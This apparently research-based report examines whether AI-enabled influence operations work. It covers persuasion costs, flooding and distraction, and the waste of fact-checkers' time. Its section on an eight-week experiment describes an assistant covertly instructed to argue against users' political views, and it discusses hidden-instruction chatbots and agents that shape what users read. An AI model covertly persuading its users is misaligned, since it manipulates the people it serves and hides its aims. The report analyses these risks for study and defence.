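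Most of DC Weekly's articles were probably meant less to persuade readers than to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that an occasional invented story, such as the one about President Zelenskyy's yachts, would pass for news. The survey couldn't show how many people read the site.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave it to 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. In the first group, the assistant began arguing against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups kept the normal assistant, but one of them also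 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval: almost exactly zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

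One reason is that the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with links to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the figure to 60%.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words naming basic income in each conversation, against 212 in the open chat. Timing also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the subject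 in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations. That group wasn't random, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that an open conversation is two or three times as persuasive as a fresh hidden argument, rather than ten.

People with the biased assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the study, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show how many dissatisfied users would have stopped using it without the payments.

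The experiment closely matches a covert operation in which a company, or a government with power over one, secretly changes a chatbot's instructions. Most operators have no such control and must find their own audience.

### What a laboratory provides and an operation lacks

Attention is the biggest difference. Participants in the contest with experts had signed up for a paid study and spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

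Most experiments also tell people that they are talking to AI, whereas a fake persona claims to be human. This difference could make the laboratory figures too high or too low. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. On that evidence, hiding the AI makes an operation less persuasive.

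Tomaino's example topic is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on immigration and found no difference between a chatbot that said it was AI and one that claimed to be human. Their experiment more closely resembles an influence operation, though neither experiment tested a persona that people had known for months.

In a real campaign, voters usually hear opposing arguments, but experiments normally give each participant one persuader and no opponent. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same people, much of the effect might cancel out. Opponents can also attack a chatbot's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

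Experiments with a single conversation may understate how well AI-generated propaganda persuades, because they can't capture repetition. Operations often repeat the same claim across many accounts, and people tend to find a claim more believable the more often they meet it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the possibility that operators will use AI to reword a claim each time instead of pasting the same text.

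### What does it cost to persuade one person?

Attention costs money, so a weak message that reaches people cheaply can be a better buy than a strong one that reaches them expensively. Dividing the cost of reaching one person by the persuasion effect puts the two on the same scale:

cost per persuaded person = cost per person exposed ÷ effect

If it costs $2 to get someone into a conversation, and the conversation persuades 4 in every 100 people, each persuaded person costs $2 ÷ 0.04 = $50.

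Chen and colleagues used this method to compare chatbots with video advertisements. In their immigration experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points some weeks later. They used the 5-point figure to calculate costs for both. Getting someone to chat cost $3.68 through ordinary Meta advertisements, $2.64 with the $1 payment and $2.39 through Prolific, a service that recruits people for research. That comes to $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded person.

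Showing someone a video costs far less, about 5 cents at 2024 election prices. But the researchers cut the video's effect from the laboratory figure of 5 points to 0.05 to allow for inattentive viewers. That gives $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100, which makes chatbots look cheaper.

This conclusion depends on how the researchers treated the two laboratory results. They reduced the video's effect by 99% and left the chatbot's effect untouched, a choice they acknowledge as a limitation. The 1% was also the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, and using it for both methods reverses the ranking:

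| Method | Cost per person reached | Video keeps 1% of its effect, chatbot keeps 100% | Both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

A chatbot might need a smaller reduction, since anyone who types a reply is paying some attention. But even without a reduction, it would cost at least $48, about seven times as much as the video in the last column. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people recruited through Prolific, so some reduction seems necessary.

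Scale is also a limit. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a 5-point effect across all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. The researchers estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

An influence operation that starts conversations from fake accounts doesn't buy advertisements, and the AI cost Chen and colleagues only about 5 cents per conversation. If a conversation had a 5-point effect and there were no other costs, each persuaded person would cost $1. The real figure must be higher, because the operator also pays for staff and for replacing suspended accounts, and gets nothing from people who ignore its messages. Nobody has published those costs for a real operation, so the price of persuading someone this way is unknown.

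### The sceptics and their critics

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, media and misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that fears about AI and elections go beyond the evidence. They point out that attempts at mass persuasion have small effects whatever tools are used, and that AI did not dominate recent campaigns. People already had more misleading content available than they would ever look at, so producing more of it cheaply changes little.

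Experiments since then have not changed this position much. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the newest models are very persuasive but argues that turning this into real influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now, and finds no sign of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, also thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab, but warns that AI's skill at persuasion is much harder to measure than its skill at mathematics or cybersecurity.

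The sceptics are right that attention is the main obstacle, and the eight-week experiment supports them. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence because it rules out only large effects, and an effect too small for surveys to detect can still decide a close race. Operators have also had little time to use the models that beat debaters.

Attention may also become easier to get. People already bring their questions to chatbots, and some form attachments to them. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The evidence for this is thin so far. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden arguments seemed to work better on people who trusted the assistant, but the difference could easily have been chance. However, four weeks of planning trips and checking facts with an assistant isn't much of a relationship, so the experiment can't show how persuasive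 a chatbot could be after two years as someone's companion.

An assistant that does more than chat would also have more chances to persuade its user. Once the researchers could use the news digest and the home page, the share of people who encountered the hidden arguments nearly doubled in three weeks. An agent that chooses what its user reads or drafts their messages could have even more chances, without starting a political conversation.

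Some users start the conversation themselves by asking a chatbot how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would receive 10,000 requests for a recommendation.

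Future models may also persuade better than any tested so far. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, places today's systems within the human range of persuasiveness and thinks they could soon exceed it. The British experiments only partly support this. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of less than two points, although better training produced larger gains. A more persuasive model would still have to reach people, and in the eight-week experiment four in ten never encountered the argument.

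Even small effects can matter if the audience is large enough. If a fifth of voters used an assistant with hidden instructions, and it won over one in a hundred of them, support would rise by 0.2 percentage points across the electorate and the margin would move by 0.4. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of about one point for basic income, with an interval from 1.6 points in the unintended direction to 3.7 in the intended one. They expect a smaller effect in a high-profile election, where more people have already made up their minds.

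## Can an operation succeed by redirecting or crowding out attention?

An operation that changes nobody's opinion may still change what people talk about or what they can find. In a randomised trial, a few small American news outlets measurably increased national discussion of the subjects they wrote about. The evidence on covert operations is weaker. Researchers have shown that the Chinese government posts on a huge scale, apparently to distract people, but they haven't shown how well this works.

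### Distraction, flooding and agenda-setting

Suppose a factory explodes and the provincial government would rather people not discuss it. The government's operators could try distraction, filling social media with posts about a coming festival in the hope that people will talk about that instead. They could try flooding, which means publishing thousands of empty posts that mention the factory, so that anyone who searches for its name struggles to find real news. In agenda-setting, operators pick a subject, such as an opposition leader's taxes, and try to get people discussing it, whether or not there is an unwelcome story to hide.

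None of these methods requires anyone to think better of the government, but each has to be measured differently. Successful distraction reduces the number of posts about the explosion. Flooding increases it, because the operators' own posts mention the factory. An analyst who counted mentions would therefore conclude that the story was getting more attention, just as it became harder to follow. For agenda-setting, the analyst has to count discussion of the opposition leader's taxes.

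### The emails from Zhanggong

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 social media posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. The writers had posted these under instruction and sent copies to the office as proof of the work. Chinese internet users call such people the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. Nearly all of these writers worked for government agencies, and the researchers found no sign that anyone paid them by the post.

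These writers hardly ever argued with the government's critics, though journalists and most academics had assumed that they did. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs and patriotic slogans. Another 14% praised officials or policies, or made mild suggestions, without answering anyone. In a random sample of 200 posts, the researchers found no arguments and no taunting of foreign countries.

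The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when Chinese families honour their dead. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, that July, an internal email sent at 5:30 p.m. highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. the district had told the city it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

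Zhanggong might have been unusual, so the researchers looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties. They picked accounts that had responded to the county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer, and found that 64% of those accounts' posts were cheerleading. They also sent private messages asking account owners whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of the suspected writers who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% among known writers from the leak and 19% among other users.

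### How solid is the figure of 448 million?

King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts in 2013. They scaled up from the leak in four steps:

1. The leak contained 30,215 posts from one year. It included 202 of the 1,031 Zhanggong accounts that seemed to exist only for this work, so the researchers multiplied by 1,031/202 and got 154,216 posts for the district.
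2. Dividing by the district's estimated internet users gave 0.531 posts per user.
3. Applying that rate to the surrounding province, Jiangxi, gave 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing by Jiangxi's internet users gave 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gave 448 million.

The method assumes the rate per user doesn't vary from place to place, so it should be the same in steps 2 and 4. It rises because the researchers put the number of internet users in Jiangxi at about 20 million in step 3 but 14.68 million in step 4. With the same number in both steps, the national total would be 0.531 × 617.58 million, or about 328 million. Both totals also depend on one district being typical of the country, so "hundreds of millions" is as precise as the evidence allows.

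By the researchers' figures, a little over half of the 448 million posts went to government websites. The other 212 million made up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts on commercial sites. (The researchers give the ratio as one in 178, which matches the full 448 million.) So few posts would crowd out very little if they were spread evenly over the year. Any effect would have to come from concentrating them at particular moments and on particular sites.

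### Intent without a measured effect

The Shanshan emails are good evidence that the office wanted to distract people, because the office pointed out the riots and then produced hundreds of posts about other things within hours. It also instructed writers to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". King and colleagues take "emergency events" to mean those that could bring crowds onto the streets.

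The holiday bursts are weaker evidence, since a propaganda office may praise martyrs on Martyrs' Day because it does so every year. King and colleagues reply that officials also fear protests around Qingming and political meetings. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the posts are routine. So much happens in China that some awkward event will precede almost any burst, and the researchers accept that they can't establish what caused each one.

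The leak provides even less evidence about the effect. King and colleagues write that they are "not able to quantify how distracting these posts are in practice", and they don't know whether the posts reduced discussion of the riots. China's propaganda authorities also censor posts that could lead to protests, so discussion of a riot could die down even if the distraction had no effect.

### Letting a coin decide when the news runs

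To measure an effect on public discussion, researchers need to know how much discussion there would have been anyway. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) ran 35 experiments with 33 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets wrote articles on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news. A presidential speech on immigration planned for one of the weeks, for example, would have ruled out an immigration experiment. They then flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run, and used the other week as the comparison.

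The articles increased the number of Twitter posts in the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day. The effect had nearly disappeared by the sixth day, after an average of 13,166 extra posts. King, Schneer and White describe this as a 62.7% increase, but they compare a week of extra posts with a single day's normal volume. Relative to the whole week's normal volume, the increase was 10.4%.

The number of different users posting on the policy area rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the extra posts didn't just come from the same users posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, since people who already agreed may have spoken up.

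This is strong evidence that a handful of publishers can set an agenda, at least for a few days in a quiet week. It doesn't show that fake accounts can, because the outlets had real readers and published openly. The method is also slow. The researchers couldn't hide a national conversation from half the country to create a control group, so each pair of weeks gave only one comparison, and they spent nearly five years arranging enough of them.

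### Topics fade anyway

Analysts can use similar events to estimate how much attention a subject would normally have received, then compare that estimate with the attention it did receive. They can do this even for an operation that has already run, when random assignment is no longer possible.

Without a forecast, distraction nearly always looks successful. In the trial's supplementary material, King, Schneer and White report that page views of the articles fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth, or about 47% a day if the decline was steady. A story about the factory explosion that faded at the same rate would go from 100,000 readers on Monday to 53,000 on Tuesday, 28,000 on Wednesday and 15,000 on Thursday. Operators who started posting about the festival on Tuesday could truthfully tell the governor on Thursday that readership had fallen by 72% since Tuesday, even if their posts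 had no effect.

A forecast of 15,000 readers for Thursday would undermine that claim. If the actual number was 10,000, distraction might explain only the missing 5,000. But if similar stories usually have between 5,000 and 40,000 readers by then, 10,000 is within the normal range. How long a story stays prominent is also uncertain evidence of distraction, because a new death toll or an arrest can revive the story whatever the operators do.

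A subject's share of discussion can also mislead because an operation's own posts can lower it without changing what real people say. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 local posts are about the explosion. If the operators add 10,000 posts about the festival, the explosion's share drops from 10% to 5%. Analysts can avoid this problem by excluding the operation's posts or by counting real people instead of posts. They also need a forecast of what the conversation about President Zelenskyy would have been without the Russian campaign Storm-1516 to interpret the campaign's 8% share of it, since its stories may have displaced other talk about him or just added to it.

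Operators who join a popular debate can easily get credit for its growth. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a probably Chinese operation whose accounts posed as Americans and criticised US data centres. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told the news site CyberScoop that the operation had jumped onto "a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". Any later growth in that debate could have come entirely from Americans who never saw the fake accounts. Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that X said in August that it had found 200,000 Chinese bots, 200 of which focused on data centres. Neither number gives the bots' share of the discussion, because some accounts post far more often than others.

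It can help to look at what happens when an operation is interrupted. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots had gone quiet. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in discussion of Germany's AfD, Reform UK or Trump's MAGA movement. Either bots were writing few of the posts or they were running on other servers.

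### Can a searcher still find the story?

Flooding succeeds if people who look for information fail to find it. An analyst can test this by running the searches that ordinary people would run and recording whether a genuine report appears near the top.

A simple model shows how large a flood has to be. Assume that a platform lists the newest posts first, that genuine posts and the operation's posts arrive in a random mix, and that people read ten results. If a fraction f of the posts comes from the operation, the chance of seeing at least one genuine post is

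1 − f¹⁰

If a searcher reads ten posts picked at random and half of all posts are the operation's, the chance of seeing at least one genuine post is 99.9%. The chance is still 65% when the operation's share is 90%, and it falls to about 10% when the share is 99%. An operation would therefore need around 99,000 posts to hide 1,000 genuine ones from about 90% of searchers.

The results depend on the search terms. Someone who knows the factory's name may find the story easily, while someone who types "explosion" may not. A failed search doesn't prove flooding either, because censors may have removed the story or few people may have written about it. The best comparison is the same search with the operation's posts taken out, which usually only the platform can run. (Searchers who ask a chatbot instead face the separate problem of content written for machines.)

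### A surge after a massacre

Even a suspiciously timed surge in posts may have nothing to do with the news. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied 734,173 accounts on X that mostly repeated identical Chinese text. The accounts' activity jumped on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. An observer who knew about the Zhanggong emails might well have suspected an attempt to crowd out news of the killings.

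The researchers counted the posts that used words connected with the attack. The repetitive accounts wrote 207,534 posts containing text during the surge, and only three (0.001%) used such words, compared with 0.316% of posts by ordinary Chinese-language accounts. A broader list added the names of the city and of an airshow there that week, since posts with those words would appear in the same searches. With that list, the figures were 0.074% and 0.475%. Someone searching for the attack would therefore have seen very few posts from the repetitive accounts.

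Money is a better explanation, because on 8 November X had started paying users for engagement from its paying subscribers, and words about payouts were seven times as common in the repetitive accounts' posts as in those of ordinary accounts. Ichikawa and colleagues still call this finding tentative. Their data covered only posts that X had classified as Japanese, and the number of ordinary Chinese-language accounts in the data also rose about sevenfold that day, so X may have changed how it classified posts.

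Counting words about the attack can detect flooding but not distraction, because operators who want to change the subject will avoid those words. Praise and good wishes made up 39.5% of the surge, which resembles Zhanggong. But another 43% was sexual or dating offers, requests for likes and offers of money, which a government trying to calm the public would be unlikely to post.

A study can also miss flooding because of how it samples posts. Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, studied the 2022 Iranian protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in police custody. They found that the pro-government accounts behind popular tweets mostly belonged to real people who weren't coordinating and who relied mainly on insults. But the sample included only tweets with more than 1,000 likes in a day, so it would have left out ignored posts even if thousands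 of them had clogged the protest hashtag.

### Does cheap text matter in a ranked feed?

Influence operations could produce text in bulk before AI. Chinese officials wrote their posts by hand, and the accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues studied published about 495 million posts by copying. AI mainly adds variety. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) points out that a model can express one message in many wordings, which weakens detection based on exact duplicates. Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) instead looks for clusters of AI-written messages on the same topic at the same time, and finds growing amounts of AI content and coordination in data from the 2024 US election. This measures output and doesn't show whether the messages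 crowded out other content.

OpenAI has described several uses of AI for mass posting, at least one of which got very little attention. In a case it called "Nine emdash Line", operators generated large numbers of comments for several platforms, but OpenAI said that often only their own accounts replied or reposted. Another ChatGPT user called the accounts it ran a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms, but the name isn't evidence that they flooded any. The Chinese police-linked campaign against dissidents was larger. Its status reports described mass posting by thousands of fake accounts, with help from AI models running on the operators' own computers, but OpenAI relied heavily on the operators' own descriptions of this work.

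Most feeds rank posts by how likely each user is to react, so a thousand posts that nobody reacts to may stay out of sight. In another Chinese-language flood on X, the repetitive accounts' share of all posts in Ichikawa and colleagues' data rose from under 6% in April 2025 to nearly 23% in June. Posting by accounts outside the Chinese-language group changed by less than 20%, so the flood doesn't seem to have driven other people away, though they may have had more trouble finding each other's posts.

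Which accounts post the text seems to matter more than how much text there is, so an operator may gain more from a few popular accounts than from a million extra posts. In an operation OpenAI called Fish Food, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main reason for the difference.

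Volume still matters where the newest posts appear first or the audience is small, as in some hashtag pages, comment threads and local forums. This would help explain the Chinese government's preference for its own websites, where a few hundred comments can fill a page. Operators can also try to manipulate recommendation algorithms, a tactic that the Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) lists alongside mass AI content and automated accounts. Even a small number of empty posts could hide a story if fake likes push them to the top, and a count of the posts would then badly understate the damage.

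## Can an operation succeed by using up its opponents' time and money?

An operation can waste an institution's time and money even if the public never sees its content. Since 2023, a pro-Russian operation has sent newsrooms and fact-checkers tens of thousands of emails asking them to check invented stories. Researchers have counted the emails and many of the articles that followed, but not the working hours newsrooms lost, so the size of the damage is unknown.

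Cost imposition means making opponents or institutions spend time, money or staff on a response. It differs from distraction, which targets the public's attention. The government that posted about a festival after a factory explosion was trying to distract the public. If it had instead sent the local newspaper 500 false reports of other explosions, the reporters might have spent the day phoning fire stations, even if no reader ever saw the reports. The newspaper might then have published less about the factory, so cost imposition can lead to distraction. But an analyst would look for evidence of cost imposition in staff timesheets and evidence of distraction in what people were discussing.

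### "Please check"

The emails to newsrooms are part of Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisations CheckFirst and Reset Tech, describes how it works. The operators put a real news outlet's logo on a fake video or image and post it on Russian-language Telegram channels. Kremlin-aligned websites then publish it, and fake accounts on X tag newsrooms and ask them to verify it. Finally, Gmail users posing as concerned citizens email the links to newsrooms, with subject lines such as "Please check". One fake Al Jazeera video was about a Ukrainian refugee who had supposedly set fire to a DNA testing centre after learning that he was only 8% Ukrainian.

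The researchers collected 221 emails from 20 organisations and found that accounts on X had targeted more than 800. A September update, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload: A Growing Disinformation Threat* (2024), used a larger data set and counted about 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations since January. Much of the increase comes from better data, although the operators also sent more emails during the Paris Olympics. The third report, summarised in CheckFirst's *Operation Overload: An AI fuelled escalation*, counts over 700 emails since September 2024, but this includes only those the researchers recorded. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article, gives a total of up to 170,000.

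AI has made the fakes easier to produce. The third report covers nearly 600 different items, many of them AI-generated or deceptively edited, including some that imitate journalists' voices. Debunk.org, one of the targets, analysed the 339 emails it had received and reported in *AI-powered propaganda* that more than half of the visual material was altered or AI-generated.

The operation was still running in late 2026. Smirnova and Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026) documented 141 videos about German elections in two months, with false claims about 53 politicians. Euronews' *Pro-Kremlin actors launch large scale disinformation campaign targeting Armenia's elections* (2026) reported 343 videos by early May, and in November its *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) reported another wave. These video counts don't show whether newsrooms still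 get emails at the earlier rate.

### What response did the operators want?

Atanasova and colleagues think the operators mainly wanted to exhaust fact-checkers, but also wanted publicity from the debunks. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, finds more support for the publicity aim. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails in February 2024, the sender asked whether as many people as possible could see the outlet's work. That question is the only direct evidence of what the operators wanted, and it isn't conclusive, because a real concerned citizen might have asked it too.

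An operation's aim affects which results matter. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from the research institute ISD, judged that the operation had largely failed. X had removed 73% of the posts that ISD sampled from the second quarter of 2025, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The remaining posts got little engagement from real users. This is good evidence that the operation wasn't persuading the public. But an operation can take up fact-checkers' time without public engagement, and removing a post from X doesn't spare them from dealing with an email they have already received.

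### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

Public bodies that invite comments are also easy to flood. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw a handful of comments.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the Los Angeles Times, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't say who had paid for it. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but that doesn't prove the gas company paid.

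The evidence doesn't establish either claim in the GovTech headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. Planning Magazine noted in June 2026 that the regulator had reached no definite conclusion about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless describes the emails as AI-generated.

There is better evidence that some of the emails were forged. The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had written the emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If most of the senders had agreed to take part, the campaign was closer to ordinary lobbying than to an influence operation.

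Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an interest in claiming credit. People inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. However, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Two members switching sides would have reversed the vote, so the emails could have changed the result, but it is not known whether any member voted because of them.

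If they did, the campaign succeeded by misleading officials about public opinion, and the staff hours spent tracing senders were a side effect. The same is true of a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a group accused of using AI against heat-pump rules claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. The oil company Chevron had funded the group, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026).

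A flood of fake responses to a 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping apparently failed because officials caught it. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of 118,756 responses, 76% of which the health department had identified as fraudulent. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans for disposable vapes. If the department had counted the fakes, and all of them had opposed the plans, support would have appeared to be about 19%. A summary shared by Moskovitz (2026) attributes the fakes to "AI bots", but most of them answered multiple-choice questions, which a simple script can do.

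### The cost ratio

To compare what the two sides spend, an analyst can divide the defenders' cost by the operator's cost:

cost ratio = defenders' cost ÷ operator's cost

Suppose an operator spends $100 producing 1,000 fake tips. If fact-checkers who earn $40 an hour spend 30 minutes on each tip, checking them all costs $20,000, or 200 times what the operator spent. If they learn to recognise the fakes and spend only one minute on each, the cost falls to $667, or about 7 times what the operator spent.

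Other assumptions also change the answer:

| Assumption | Defenders' cost | Operator's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on every tip | $20,000 | $100 | 200 |
| 30 minutes on every tip, and the operator also pays for 80 hours of work at $20 | $20,000 | $1,700 | 12 |
| 30 minutes on 20 tips, one minute on the rest | $1,053 | $100 | 11 |
| One minute on every tip | $667 | $100 | 7 |
| 30 minutes on every tip, with a $50 fee to submit one | $20,000 | $50,100 | 0.4 |

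The second row matters because AI lowers the cost of writing the tips but not necessarily the cost of the people who run the operation. Fake comments could be expensive before generative AI. According to *Grassroots bot campaigns are coming* (2021), American telecommunications companies paid millions of dollars for a campaign that produced 8.5 million public comments and half a million letters. Even if they paid only $2 million, each comment or letter would have cost about 22 cents, twice as much as a tip in the example.

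The fee in the last row is based on the €50 that Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information charges for each appeal over access to environmental records. A fee like that would make a flood expensive, and in the example the office would collect more in fees than it spent on checking. But honest people would also have to pay the fee, and the ratio doesn't include what they pay.

Estimates for Operation Overload depend just as much on checking time. At 30 minutes each, the 71,000 emails of 2024 would have taken 35,500 hours to check, worth about $1.4 million at $40 an hour. At one minute each, they would have taken about 1,200 hours, or less than five hours for each of the 250 organisations. The higher figure is unrealistic because the operators sent the same stories repeatedly, and a newsroom that has checked a story doesn't need to check it again.

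A single check can still take a lot of staff time, both in the newsroom and at other institutions. For *Russian disinformation targets German elections*, journalists at Deutsche Welle asked the police and a university about false claims about one man, so staff at all three institutions spent time on the check.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean an operation succeeded. The $20,000 in the example is 500 hours of work. Fifty large newsrooms could share that without much trouble, but it might paralyse a two-person election office in the week before a vote. A government might gladly spend $40,000 to paralyse that office, even though the ratio would be only 0.5. Analysts therefore need to compare the hours lost with the hours the target had available.

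### Defenders can choose how much to respond

Fact-checkers in southeastern Europe had learned to ignore most of the emails by early 2025. In SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE*, a member of the Croatian organisation Faktograf recalls that the first few looked like genuine enquiries. Then suspicious attachments and Telegram links appeared, and fact-checkers across Europe warned one another. A colleague in Montenegro still resented "every wasted minute", but the emails hadn't disrupted the newsroom's work overall. These recollections aren't time records, but they suggest that a ratio measured in the first month would greatly overstate the time lost later.

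If a newsroom deals with a flood of fake tips by deleting nine out of ten unsolicited messages unread, it will probably delete nine out of ten genuine tips as well. An analyst who counted only the time spent on fakes would miss the lost tips and record an improvement.

Public bodies usually have less freedom to ignore what they receive. Black points out that British authorities have to consult the public to avoid legal challenges. An official who throws out comments that look artificial may also throw out the views of real people who used AI to help write them. A regulator may therefore be unable to use the defence that worked for Faktograf.

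### What would the staff have done otherwise?

Some of the time fact-checkers spend on fake tips isn't lost, because debunking is their job. Atanasova and colleagues found that Ukrainian and other eastern European organisations were among the most active in debunking Operation Overload's stories. The operation did them little harm if they would otherwise have spent those hours on equally important Russian fakes, but if they gave up an investigation into a corrupt minister, the loss was far greater than their wages.

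Public offices also receive more AI-written material for reasons unrelated to any operation. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the Irish office ended email appeals after receiving long AI-written submissions, some inaccurate or irrelevant. The office said it had no evidence that appeals were automated, and people were apparently just using chatbots to write them. If an operation had sent a large number of fake appeals in the same month, an analyst who attributed all the extra work to the operation would have overstated its effect.

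Staff suggested that a web form would limit the length of appeals and make them quicker to read, though some worried about people who aren't comfortable with technology. A better form or a training course can save time for years, so it would be wrong to count its full cost as damage from one operation.

### When any response counts as a win

Atanasova and colleagues set out to assess how much of fact-checkers' time and money Operation Overload had used up, but counted articles instead. They found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets about roughly 50 fakes, an average of five per fake. They concluded that the operation was straining the resources of fact-checkers and journalists.

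The number of articles is weak evidence of that strain. Some were news reports about other organisations' debunks and may have taken minutes to write. A debunk can also do some good, for example by warning readers who were about to share a false story. And if every debunk counts as a success for the operators, they can hardly fail, because they either waste fact-checkers' time or have their story go unchallenged. The official denials that followed Dark Clark's stories would likewise count as damage, even if each took only five minutes.

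Atanasova and colleagues found that dozens of articles sometimes covered the same fake, which suggests that some of the time spent on checking was avoidable. If 20 newsrooms each spend three hours checking a video, they use 60 hours. If one newsroom checks it and the other 19 each spend ten minutes reading the result, they use just over six. Most of the 60 hours are lost because the newsrooms don't share their work, although the operators caused the loss by writing to all of them.

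### What newsrooms would need to record

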